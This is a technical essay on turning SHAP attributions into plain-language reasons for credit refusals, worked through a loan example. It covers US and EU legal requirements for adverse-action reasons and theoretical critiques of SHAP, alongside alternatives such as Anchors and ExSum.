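"High" and "low" make no sense for an unordered category such as contract type, so the program should name the category the person is in ("because you have a month-to-month contract"). For yes/no features, someone has to write two phrases by hand, such as "you have technical support" and "you have no technical support", or the program will produce phrases like "their Tech Support is no". For ordered bands, the program can say "in the highest band". Small counts usually read best as numbers, so "you missed two payments" is better than "your missed payments are high".

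Missing values need their own phrase. (A blank in the applicant's record is different from a feature that SHAP treats as unknown during its calculation.) Many programs fill in a blank income with an average before the model runs. In a linear model, a blank filled with the background average has a SHAP value of exactly zero, so the text won't mention it. With a different model or filling rule, the SHAP value may be large, and the letter could then mention "your income of 47,000" to someone who never stated an income. The program has to record which values were blank and write "because we had no information about your income". This is also more useful to the applicant, who can supply the missing figure. If the model has a separate yes/no column for "income missing", that column's SHAP value should be added to income's.

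Words such as "mainly" indicate how large a contribution was. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) tried to convey size in words in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning* (NLG stands for natural-language generation). They turned LIME weights into text to explain why a neural network trained on the German Credit data had refused an applicant. Their program used templates for the content and SimpleNLG, a library that handles grammar, for the finished sentences.

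The absolute values of the weights in this example sum to 1.033. A current account in debit has a weight of −0.409, or 40% of the total, and the text calls it "the single greatest contribution". Having no known assets (16%) and having little in savings (15%) are "other important variables". The text describes the remaining six as minor influences. It also adds up the weights on each side and reports that 81% of the influence was towards refusing credit and 19% towards giving it.

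The percentages are easy to misread. The text states that the current account "produced 40% of the whole decision", but 40% is its share of the total absolute weight, and a refusal can't be divided into percentages. The text also groups the minor influences by direction, with the reasons for refusal first, so the amount of credit (3%) appears before free housing (9%), which counted in the applicant's favour.

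Forrest and colleagues gave the text to 23 people and a table of the same weights to 16 others. Readers of the text rated their own understanding higher, at 4.35 out of 5 against 3.63. But they were worse at picking out the variables that favoured giving credit, scoring 0.64 on average against 0.90 for readers of the table. The test used a single decision and few participants, but the result is plausible because the text mentioned all nine variables and put the positive ones last. Forrest and colleagues concluded that the text overloaded readers and should mention only the important causes.

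Another risk of ordinal words is that "second most important" can sound like a firm finding when the ranking depends on a small difference. The package's guide, *Explanations in natural language*, uses describe() on a model that estimates which Titanic passengers survived. For one passenger, a faster approximation of the SHAP values makes country the second most important variable, at −0.034, and age the third, at −0.031, a difference of only 0.003. With the SHAP values themselves, age is second, at −0.033, and country is no longer among the first three.

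Prabhakaran and colleagues use the phrase "mainly supported" in all their templates for positive contributors, even if the shapes named add very little. A program could instead reserve "mainly" for texts in which the named supporting features make up more than half of the total support.

### When nothing on the list supports the outcome

Sometimes every feature kept after the ranking opposes the outcome. If the aligned values of all the features add up to a positive number, at least one feature must support the outcome, and the program can find it further down the ranking. It could then write, "Several smaller factors led to this decision. The largest was your short time in your current job."

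If the sum is zero or negative, there may be no supporting feature at all. The applicant whom the lender approves at an estimated risk of 0.25 would be such a case if her only nonzero values were +0.03 for her debt and +0.02 for her short time in her job. A template that begins "We approved your application because" has nothing true to put next. As with the clinic's patient, the fallback should give the estimate, the average and the limit:

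"We approved your application because we estimate your risk of default at 25%, which is below our limit of 30%. Your risk is above the average of 20% because of your debt and your short time in your current job."

Existing programs deal with this in different ways. The procedure that Rossberg and colleagues list omits the caveat when there are no opposing features, but it has no instruction for when there are no supporting ones. iBreakDown mostly avoids the problem, because its texts explain why a prediction is above or below average, never why someone made a decision. Its one-sentence version names the most important variable only if that variable raises an above-average prediction or lowers a below-average one. Otherwise it prints the prediction alone because, according to a comment in the code, the explanation would be too complex for one sentence.

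If no type of shape has a positive total, MorphoSHAP prints that the background context is the primary support for the prediction. "No shape supported the prediction" would be safer, because the method never measures the background separately. Its base value is the model's score for the picture with all the shapes greyed out and the rest left intact. In these cases that score is at least as high as the score for the full picture, which gives the printed claim some basis, but the base value also includes whatever the model would give the class for any picture and the effect of the grey patches.

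### The loan letter from start to finish

In the loan example, the applicant's debt band had a SHAP value of +0.14. Suppose the model stores the band in five yes/no columns, which receive these values:

| Column | Applicant | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Debt in band 4 | yes | +0.08 |
| Debt in band 0 | no | +0.04 |
| Debt in band 1 | no | +0.02 |
| Debt in band 2 | no | +0.01 |
| Debt in band 3 | no | −0.01 |

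The letter announces a refusal, so the signs stay as they are. Without the second step, the missed payments, at +0.09, would outrank the largest debt column and become the first reason. The second reason could then be that her debt is in the highest band, and the fourth that it is not in the lowest. Adding up the five debt columns gives the debt band a total of +0.14 and puts it back in first place.

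The total absolute attribution is now 0.34. A cut-off of 5% is 0.017, which removes the number of cards. The program keeps the three largest of the other features:

| Feature | Aligned total | Share of 0.34 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt band | +0.14 | 41% | supporting |
| Missed payments | +0.09 | 26% | supporting |
| Income | −0.05 | 15% | opposing |
| Time in current job | +0.03 | 9% | not in the first three |
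| Age of oldest account | −0.02 | 6% | not in the first three |
| Number of cards | +0.01 | 3% | below the cut-off |

The debt band is an ordered category at its top value, so its phrase is "your debt is in the highest band". The number of missed payments is a small count, so its phrase is "you missed two payments". The income of 52,000 is above the background average of 47,000 and counts against refusal, so it gets the phrase for a high value with an opposing sign.

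The two supporting features contribute 0.23 of the 0.27 that supports the refusal, or 85%, which justifies "mainly". The program puts the supporting clauses first, in order of size, and the opposing clause last. It then adds the estimate, the average and the limit:

"We refused your application mainly because your debt is in the highest band and you missed two payments, although your income of 52,000 is above the average for all applicants. We estimated your risk of default at 40%. The average is 20%, and we refuse applications above 30%."

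Other selection rules would give the applicant a different letter from the same totals:

| Program | Features it keeps | Opposing features | Applied to the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossberg and colleagues | all features in the model | in a closing caveat | four reasons, then income and oldest account |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | at most three, all supporting | left out | debt, missed payments, time in job |
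| iBreakDown with numbers | the three largest | named with "decreases" | debt, missed payments, income |
| iBreakDown without numbers | the largest only | named only if largest | debt |
| Forrest and colleagues | all features in the model | in groups by strength | all six, with 79% for refusal and 21% against |

The short text from iBreakDown seems to be an accident. The code is set up to keep three variables, but it selects them with `seq_along(nrow_df)`, which returns only 1 because `nrow_df` is a single number, so only the first variable is kept. The last sentence of the text still gives the combined contribution of everything outside the first three. For the passenger in the guide, the text names gender and then gives the contribution of "all other variables" as −0.008. His estimated chance of survival is 0.151 and the average is 0.323, so a reader who subtracted would conclude that gender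 lowered his chance by 0.164. In the version with numbers, gender lowered it by 0.099, and country and age, which the short text leaves out, lowered it by another 0.065.

A second fault affects an optional sentence about reliability, which should warn readers when a variable's contribution varies too much to be significant. The function records the result of this check in a temporary copy of the table, which R then discards, so the code as written will always call every contribution significant. Such programs are therefore worth testing on made-up values for which the right sentence is known in advance.

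### Models trained to write from a template

In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei replaced the phrase rules with language models that learned from examples. Eight computer scientists wrote 700 descriptions of attribution charts from SHAP, LIME and two other methods. The researchers checked the descriptions by hand and kept the 469 that reported the chart correctly and answered the researchers' questions. About a third failed, even though the writers knew the subject and had the chart in front of them.

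Burton and colleagues trained two language models, BART and T5, on the remaining pairs of charts and texts, which form a dataset called TEXEN. A program first fills a fixed template with the predicted class and its probability, the most influential features with their attributions, separate lists of the positive and negative features, and the least influential features. It replaces the names of features and classes with codes such as F4 and C2, which it shuffles for every case. The language model writes its text with these codes, and a last step puts the real names back.

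The codes keep the model from relying on what it has learned elsewhere about wine or employees, so it has to connect its words to the numbers. But the template contains only the attributions, not the features' values. The model can write that alcohol supported the label "high quality", but the input doesn't show whether the wine contained a lot of alcohol or a little, so none of the four phrases is possible.

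The researchers checked the texts that eight versions of BART produced for 30 test cases and marked every sentence that contained an error or made no sense. They marked 25% of the sentences from the best version and 42% from the worst. Sentences about the predicted class were usually right, with error rates between 6% and 15%. Sentences about unnamed groups of features, such as "all the remaining features", had error rates between 49% and 91%. In one printed example, the text describes three features of a house as strongly supporting the label "Basic", but the expert wrote that one of them, having a yard, counted against it.

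BART made similar mistakes in a separate test with direct questions. When asked which of the top few features were positive, it gave exactly the right list in 59% of cases, even though its input already listed the positive features. T5 gave exactly the right list in 85%.

Burton and colleagues also scored a plain template that prints the lists almost unchanged. It scored 0.05 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with the experts' descriptions, while the trained models scored between 0.14 and 0.18. The template reads badly, but it cannot give a feature the wrong sign because it copies the lists, and BLEU does not measure that kind of accuracy.

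## Reason statements in credit refusals

Lenders in the United States gave refused applicants short lists of reasons long before anyone applied SHAP to a credit model. The lender finds the factors that counted most against the applicant and prints a standard phrase for each, such as "length of employment". The list resembles the output of a SHAP template that names only the features that support the prediction. Unlike most SHAP programs, lenders have official guidance on which applicants to use for comparison.

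### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating, for example by race or sex, and Regulation B sets out how they must comply. Section 1002.9 of the regulation gives refused applicants a right to the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal letter or on request. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender cannot simply refer to its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. A loan letter that gave only the estimated risk of 40% and the limit of 30% would therefore not be enough.

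In its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if applicants would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

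This limits what a program can do about unstable signs. One option mentioned earlier was to leave out a feature if its direction changes with the comparison group. A US lender cannot leave out a principal reason, so it has to choose a comparison group first.

The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The shorter phrase avoids confusing "high" with "low", but it makes errors in the data harder to find. If the lender's records show one year in the current job when the applicant has been there for ten, she could notice the mistake from "You have been in your job for one year" but not from "length of employment".

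If an application has gaps but the lender has enough data to decide, the CFPB does not allow the lender to give the missing information as the reason for refusal. The phrase "because we had no information about your income" is therefore risky for a US lender, even if the blank raised the model's estimate. It isn't obvious what the lender should write instead, since the reasons must also describe the factors that the model scored. It is probably safest to ask for the applicant's income before running the model.

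SHAP values also explain only the model's output, and a lender's decision often depends on other steps. If a rule refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, the letter has to name the bankruptcy, whatever the SHAP values are. If an applicant passes the model and an employee then refuses her, the reasons have to come from the employee's review. If her score is borderline and an employee decides against her, the reasons have to come from both the model and the review.

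When a lender uses a credit bureau's score in refusing an applicant, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give the reasons for its own decision. The two lists can differ because they come from different models.

### Sample phrases

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters with ready-made reasons. Some of them come close to the features in the loan example:

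| Feature | Closest sample phrase | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Debt band | "Excessive obligations in relation to income" | No, because the model scores debt on its own |
| Missed payments | "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" | Yes, if she owed the payments to other lenders |
| Time in current job | "Length of employment" | Yes |
| Number of cards | None | It would need its own phrase |

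A lender cannot tick the closest reason on the list if it is inaccurate. In the appendix's example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The lender in the loan example would have to add its own phrase for the debt band, such as "amount of existing debt".

Even a phrase that matches the feature's name can be wrong. In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank had refused a mortgage because it was unsure that the applicant's income would continue, and asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal advised against this because the current income was sufficient, and suggested wording about the continuation or stability of income. A program that prints one fixed phrase for each column could make the same mistake. For example, if its income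 column included a deduction for temporary work, the SHAP value for income might count against an applicant because of that deduction, not because of the amount they earn.

### The accepted methods as background sets

The commentary describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. A different method is also acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

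For a scoring system that adds up points, these methods are the same as ranking SHAP values with two different background sets. Let $s_j(x_j)$ be the applicant's points on factor $j$, and let $\bar{s}_{j,G}$ be the average points of the comparison group $G$. Her shortfall on the factor is

$$d_j=\bar{s}_{j,G}-s_j(x_j)=-\phi_j$$

where $\phi_j$ is the SHAP value of factor $j$ for her total score, with $G$ as the background set. The factor with the largest shortfall is the one with the most negative SHAP value. In the loan example the output is a risk, not a score, so the same factor has the most positive value.

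The two groups can put the reasons in a different order. The SHAP values in the loan example come from comparing the applicant with all applicants, whose average estimate is 0.20. Suppose that the people whom the lender only just approved have an average estimate of 0.29, and that many of them also have large debts. The values could then be these:

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those just approved |
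|---|---|---|
| Debt band | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Missed payments | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Income | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Time in current job | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Age of oldest account | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Number of cards | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Total | +0.20 | +0.11 |

Debt is the first reason in one column and missed payments in the other. The lender could use either order, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same applicant different main reasons. The CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) for credit scoring introduces them as the reasons the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants", but does not specify which applicants.

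Comparing a refused applicant with people just above the pass mark helps explain the refusal because it guarantees at least one supporting feature, so the program can always find a reason. The background set of people whom the clinic did not call in gives the same guarantee, but a comparison with all applicants does not.

If the lender uses applicants close to the pass mark as the background set, there may be few of them, and SHAP values vary more when the background set is small. The lender also has to choose a new set whenever it moves the pass mark.

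A third method, which the commentary does not list, compares the applicant with everyone the lender approved. In the earlier example, this made an income of 52,000 count against the applicant, although the table above shows the same income counting in her favour when she is compared with either group the commentary accepts. A lender that used all approved applicants could therefore find it hard to show that its reasons were substantially similar to those from an accepted method.

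### When factors have no separate scores

The commentary's methods assume that each factor has its own score. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one feature depends on others, so there is no such score to compare. A lender can use SHAP values instead, but the two ways of doing this can give different answers.

Suppose a model adds 0.20 to the estimated risk of anyone who has both a large debt and a missed payment, but nothing for either alone. A refused applicant has both. The applicants just above the pass mark all have large debts but no missed payments, and among all applicants each problem is rare enough to ignore.

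The lender could use the people just above the pass mark as the background set. The missed payment would then receive the full 0.20 and the debt nothing, because everyone in that group has large debts too. The lender could instead compute everyone's SHAP values against all applicants and then subtract the average values of those just above the pass mark, which follows the wording of the commentary more literally. The refused applicant would get 0.10 for each feature, the comparison group would average about zero on both, and the two reasons would tie.

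With an additive model, the two procedures always agree. Here the first seems to better explain why the lender refused this applicant and not the others. But it would leave the debt out of the letter, even though her estimate would also have been 0.20 lower without the large debt. The commentary does not settle which result is acceptable, because it gives no measure of "substantially similar" and neither of its methods applies directly to a model like this one.

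### The rules in late 2026

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) considered whether lenders that use artificial intelligence may rely on the sample checklist when its reasons do not fit.

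The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers a long list of documents and gives general grounds for withdrawing all of them. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. The bureau also described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

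The circulars interpreted the regulation, so withdrawing them did not remove the duty to give reasons. The bureau changed the regulation itself in April 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule does three things:

- It removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group even without intending to.
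- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.
- It restricts special credit programmes for particular groups.

None of these changes concerns the reasons for a refusal. Several advocacy organisations sued, but National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* reports that the changes took effect on 21 July 2026 while the case continues. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a copy of the regulation checked for updates a month later, still contains the instruction not to tick the closest reason. A lender with a complex model therefore has much the same duties as before, but less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce them. According to the withdrawal notice, other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

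Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. A customer who sees the recorded values could spot a wrong length of employment, which a standard reason would hide.

PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a November warning from the Federal Reserve that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. Neither a reason code nor a SHAP value can rule this out. A letter could correctly name rental history as the main reason for a refusal, and the applicant would still not know whether that history was standing in for something the lender is not allowed to consider.

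### Explanations under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, which can include credit refusals. Where it allows such decisions, for example because a contract requires them, the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Only Recital 71, in the introductory part of the law, mentions a right to an explanation, and legal scholars disagree about how much legal force it has.

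*The explanation dialogues*, the study in which one participant found the SHAP plot too difficult, starts from the view that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand. The researchers showed legal experts an invented credit application and several kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which show a similar case with the opposite outcome. They collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals, then sorted the answers by theme.

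The experts in *The explanation dialogues* found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not name any method that complied with the GDPR. How well an explanation seemed to comply depended largely on whether it would help the applicant exercise her rights. The paper also raises the problem that a lender and an applicant may want different things from an explanation. The same problem applies to the choice of background set, which the lender makes and the applicant usually never hears about.

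Nine experts are too few to show how lawyers in general would judge SHAP, and the study did not test the explanations in court. Still, their main criterion is stricter than the American one. A list with "length of employment" and "amount of existing debt" may satisfy Regulation B, but it gives an applicant little help in contesting the decision. A text with her recorded values, the comparison group and the limit would help her more.

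Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) note in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that this right covers credit scoring, which the Act classifies as high-risk. The person affected can ask for a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A sentence made from SHAP values can at best help explain the main elements. To explain the system's role, the loan letter would also have to state whether the estimate of 40% led to the refusal automatically or an employee reviewed it and could have decided otherwise.

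## When the sentence reads as a rule

"Refused because debt is high" suggests that the lender refuses people with high debt and that a lower debt would have helped. SHAP values support neither inference, but readers will probably draw both. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, cites a review by Miller which found that people tend to ask what the prediction would have been if some input had been different. The framework lists rules and feature attributions as separate forms of explanation, but readers can take a sentence containing "because" as either.

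The missed payments in the loan example show how the first inference can fail. Two missed payments had a SHAP value of +0.09, and because the model is additive, that value is the same for everyone with two missed payments. If such an applicant is average in every other respect, her estimate is 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29. The lender's limit is 0.30, so it approves her. "Refused because you missed two payments" can fairly report one applicant's SHAP values even though the lender has no rule against two missed payments.

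### When less debt means more risk

The second inference can fail even in an additive model. The applicant's debt was in band 4, the highest, and had a SHAP value of +0.14. That number doesn't show how the model scores the other four bands. Suppose that all five bands are equally common, and compare two possible scales:

| Contribution to the estimate | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Average |
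|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising scale | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Peaked scale | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

On both scales, band 4 gets 0.40 − 0.26 = +0.14, and the program writes the same letter.

The contributions from the rest of this applicant's record cancel out, so her estimate equals the figure for her band. On the rising scale, moving down to band 3 would lower it from 0.40 to 0.35 and she would still be refused, but moving down to band 2 would get her the loan. On the peaked scale, moving down to band 3 would raise it to 0.60, so she would be worse off if she read the letter, paid off part of her debt and applied again.

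A flexible model could learn a peaked scale, even though it sounds odd. For example, the lender may have lent to people in the highest band only when it had other reasons to trust them, so few of them defaulted.

### Two models behind one sentence

Interactions between features cause a different problem. Suppose a model has two independent yes/no features, high debt and missed payments, each true for half of all applicants. Both are true for this applicant, and the model outputs 1, which means refusal.

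If the model refuses only people who have both problems, the base value is 0.25. Learning that a person has one problem raises the average output to 0.50, and learning that they also have the other raises it to 1. Each feature therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.375.

If either problem is enough for a refusal, the base value is 0.75. Whichever feature is added first raises the output to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each Shapley value is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125.

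"Refused because your debt is high and you missed payments" fits both a model that refuses only applicants with both problems and one that refuses anyone with either. Each feature has half of the total attribution in both models, so a program that chooses words by share would write the same sentence for both. But each model supports a different inference. If both problems are needed, lower debt would have got her the loan, but high debt alone does not lead to refusal. If either is enough, high debt always leads to refusal, but paying it off would not have helped her, because she had also missed payments.

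### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose someone uses the attributions for one case to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way near that case, for example whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. Whatever procedure they use, it has two success rates: how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and how often it rules it out when it is absent. With each rate taken at its worst over the possible models, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

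The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for additivity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of simpler functions, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for neural networks.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that agree near the case and differ far from it. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
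- The background data include cases outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

The debt bands show why these conditions matter. If bands 0 to 2 of the peaked scale contributed 0.50 instead of 0.10, and bands 3 and 4 stayed the same, the average would rise to 0.50 and the SHAP value of band 4 would change from +0.14 to −0.10. Moving from band 4 to band 3 would still raise the estimate by 0.20, so the attribution would change sign because of bands that aren't involved in that step. The original rising and peaked scales both give band 4 a SHAP value of +0.14, but moving to band 3 lowers the estimate on the rising scale and raises it on the peaked one, so nobody could work out the direction from +0.14 alone.

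The theorem doesn't apply to a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere and so can't change far from the case without also changing near it. A reader who knows that the applicant's income is above average and has a negative SHAP value can correctly conclude that more income lowers the estimate.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that any way of reading the attributions will fail for some models, but not that the lender's model is one of them. A corollary extends the theorem to recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a better outcome, which is the case that matters most for a refusal letter.

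Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. For the debt band, the lender needs to run the model only four more times, once for each of the other bands.

### Features that could not have mattered

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) criticize Shapley values on logical grounds in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their values in the case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would lose that guarantee, and each minimal set can be written as an IF–THEN rule. A feature that appears in no minimal sufficient set is irrelevant. They show that such a feature is also never needed to change the prediction, because it appears in no minimal set of changes that would do so.

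Irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values. Suppose, adapting a published example, that a lender refuses applicants who have high debt and also have missed payments, a new job, or both. Each of the three features is true for half of all applicants, independently of the others. The lender approves an applicant with low debt, no missed payments and a new job. Her low debt guarantees approval whatever the other two features are, so they are irrelevant. Yet the Shapley values for her risk of refusal are −0.417 for debt, −0.042 for missed payments and +0.083 for the new job. A program could turn these into "We approved your application because your debt is low, although you are new to your job." She might then put off changing jobs again, even though she would be approved anyway as long as her debt stayed low.

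The +0.083 comes entirely from orders in which the debt is not yet known. If nothing is known, the average output is 0.375, and learning that the applicant has a new job raises it to 0.50. Once the low debt is known, the output is 0 and the job adds nothing. As *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes in general terms, Shapley values average the output over every group of known features, while a logical explanation needs only the groups that determine the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that a method should exclude some groups when assigning importance.

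An irrelevant feature can even have the largest Shapley value. In another of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples, the output is 1 if the fourth feature is true and exactly two of the first three are true. When all four are true, the output is 0. The fourth feature is irrelevant in this case, but its Shapley value is +0.17, while the others have −0.12 each. A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. This can happen to the third feature in a model that uses it to decide whether to copy the first or the second. A program would then leave the third feature out of the text as unimportant.

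These values are exact, so better sampling would not remove the problem. It is less clear how common the problem is. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for any number of features from three or four upwards (for some faults, only odd or only even numbers), and they give minimum counts. With four yes/no features, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value in at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions (0.4%), and this minimum share shrinks as features are added. They call these bounds loose, so the true share could be far higher. Their proofs assume that all combinations of inputs are equally common. NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2023, but anyone can check the small examples by hand. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the objection to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes, and adds initial experiments on publicly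 available classifiers.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to repair the method. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes a new definition that avoids all the known problem cases, and changes to existing software that barely affect its speed. However, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still describe SHAP as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour and survey logic-based alternatives.

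### What SHAP's defenders can reply

A defender of SHAP can reply that the method is meant to explain why a prediction differs from the average, not to find sufficient or necessary features. In the apartment example from *Shapley Values*, the contributions don't imply that every apartment near a park is expensive. Sheh likewise stresses in *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators, that a SHAP estimate is valid only for the specific case.

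This answers much of the logical objection. SHAP always gives a value of zero to a feature that never affects the model's output for anyone, at least when it fills in unknown features from the whole background set. The new job affects the output for people with high debt. Someone who knew only that an applicant had a new job would be right to expect a higher risk of refusal, and +0.083 describes that correctly. Huang and Marques-Silva use "irrelevant" in a narrower sense, for a feature that is never needed given the rest of this applicant's record.

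The reply is a better defense of the SHAP values than of the sentence, because an applicant who reads "although you are new in your job" cannot know that the clause describes an average over situations in which the lender doesn't know her debt.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare this to the misreading of p-values. A p-value has a correct interpretation, but people often take it for the probability that a hypothesis is true, which they would rather know. Bordt and colleagues also argue that feature attributions have no clear interpretation at all, because methods meant to measure which features are important give very different results and so can't all be measuring the same thing. That claim seems too strong for SHAP alone, since "average change relative to the background set" is a precise meaning, though hardly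 any applicant would ask for it. Bordt and colleagues say the explanations that do answer a recognisable question include counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for a different prediction, and anchors.

### What would earn the word "rule"

An anchor is a short list of conditions, all true of the case being explained, under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. The researchers behind LIME developed the method, called Anchors. Two numbers describe each rule. *MAnchors* (2025) defines the precision of a rule $r$ for a case $x$ as

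$$\text{Precision}(r)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z \text{ satisfies } r\bigr)$$

where $z$ is a randomly generated variant of the case. The other number is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. The literature calls it coverage, and it is called case coverage here to avoid confusion with the share of the attributions that a text mentions. Among the rules whose precision is at least $\tau$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, Anchors looks for the one with the greatest case coverage.

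Applied to the two-feature models, these numbers bring out the difference that the SHAP sentence hides:

| Conditions for refusal | Case coverage | Precision if both problems are needed | Precision if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| High debt | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| High debt and missed payments | 25% | 100% | 100% |

With a required precision of 95%, the rule for the model that needs both problems to refuse an applicant is "high debt and missed payments". For the other model, either "high debt" or "missed payments" is enough on its own. The row without conditions, which shows the overall refusal rate, is also worth printing, because a precision of 80% would be unimpressive for a lender that refuses 75% of applicants anyway.

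The program can't try every rule on every case. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version of the method, which starts without conditions and adds one at a time. At each step it generates variants of the case, runs the model on them and keeps the condition that increases precision most, until the rule is precise enough. It favours short rules, which are easier to read and usually apply to more cases. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) found that the default software for text data also minimises rule length and doesn't directly maximise the number of cases covered.

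*A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2021) gives an example from health records. The rule has one condition, "M Best = 1b" (apparently a code for how far a cancer has spread), and the prediction is that the patient will die. The rule's precision is 0.96 and its case coverage is 0.22. If the generated variants resemble real patients, a sentence could accurately report this as "The model predicts death for about 96% of patients with this code, who make up 22% of the total."

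More precise rules often cover fewer cases. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compared three ways of producing rules for models built from decision trees. All the rules from Anchors exceeded its default precision threshold of 0.95. PyXAI, which derives its rules logically from the trees, almost always had a precision of exactly 1, but its "direct" rules for random forests covered fewer cases than those from the paper's own method. Anchors' rules covered relatively many cases for single trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, the most complex of the three kinds of model.

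The measured precision applies to the complete rule, and a template that shortens the rule can easily lower it. The system in *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) turns anchors into sentences and, if a rule has more than three features, mentions only the first three. The shortened rule applies to more situations, and its precision may be much lower. In the model that needs both problems, dropping one condition lowers the precision from 100% to 50%. If the whole rule doesn't fit, the program should measure the short version's precision separately or not present it as a rule.

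An anchor also doesn't show that changing the feature it names would change the decision. If a model refuses every applicant who has high debt or missed payments, "high debt" is a perfect rule for predicting refusal, but paying off the debt would not help an applicant who has also missed payments.

### Rules about the SHAP values themselves

Someone who has read several SHAP explanations might conclude that high debt always counts strongly against applicants. This is a claim about attributions, not decisions, and *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) provides a way to test such claims. An ExSum rule consists of a condition on the input and a range in which the attribution should fall when the condition holds.

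Zhou and colleagues' main example is a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48, which suggests that the model gives high values to very positive words. They turned this into a rule: words at least as positive as "memorable" have a value of 0.48 or more. The rule applies to 1.6% of all words and is correct for only 3.1% of those. To make it correct 90.4% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1. A reader can learn little more from this wider rule than that very positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

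ExSum measures this loss as sharpness, roughly the probability that the attribution of a randomly chosen word would fall outside the range. The narrow rule has a sharpness of 99.8% and the wide one 28.6%. A rule that common function words, such as "for", have values between −0.05 and 0.05 did better, but held only 64% of the time. Zhou and colleagues wrote their rules using 300 sentences and measured them on another 1,910, to avoid testing a rule on the sentences that suggested it.

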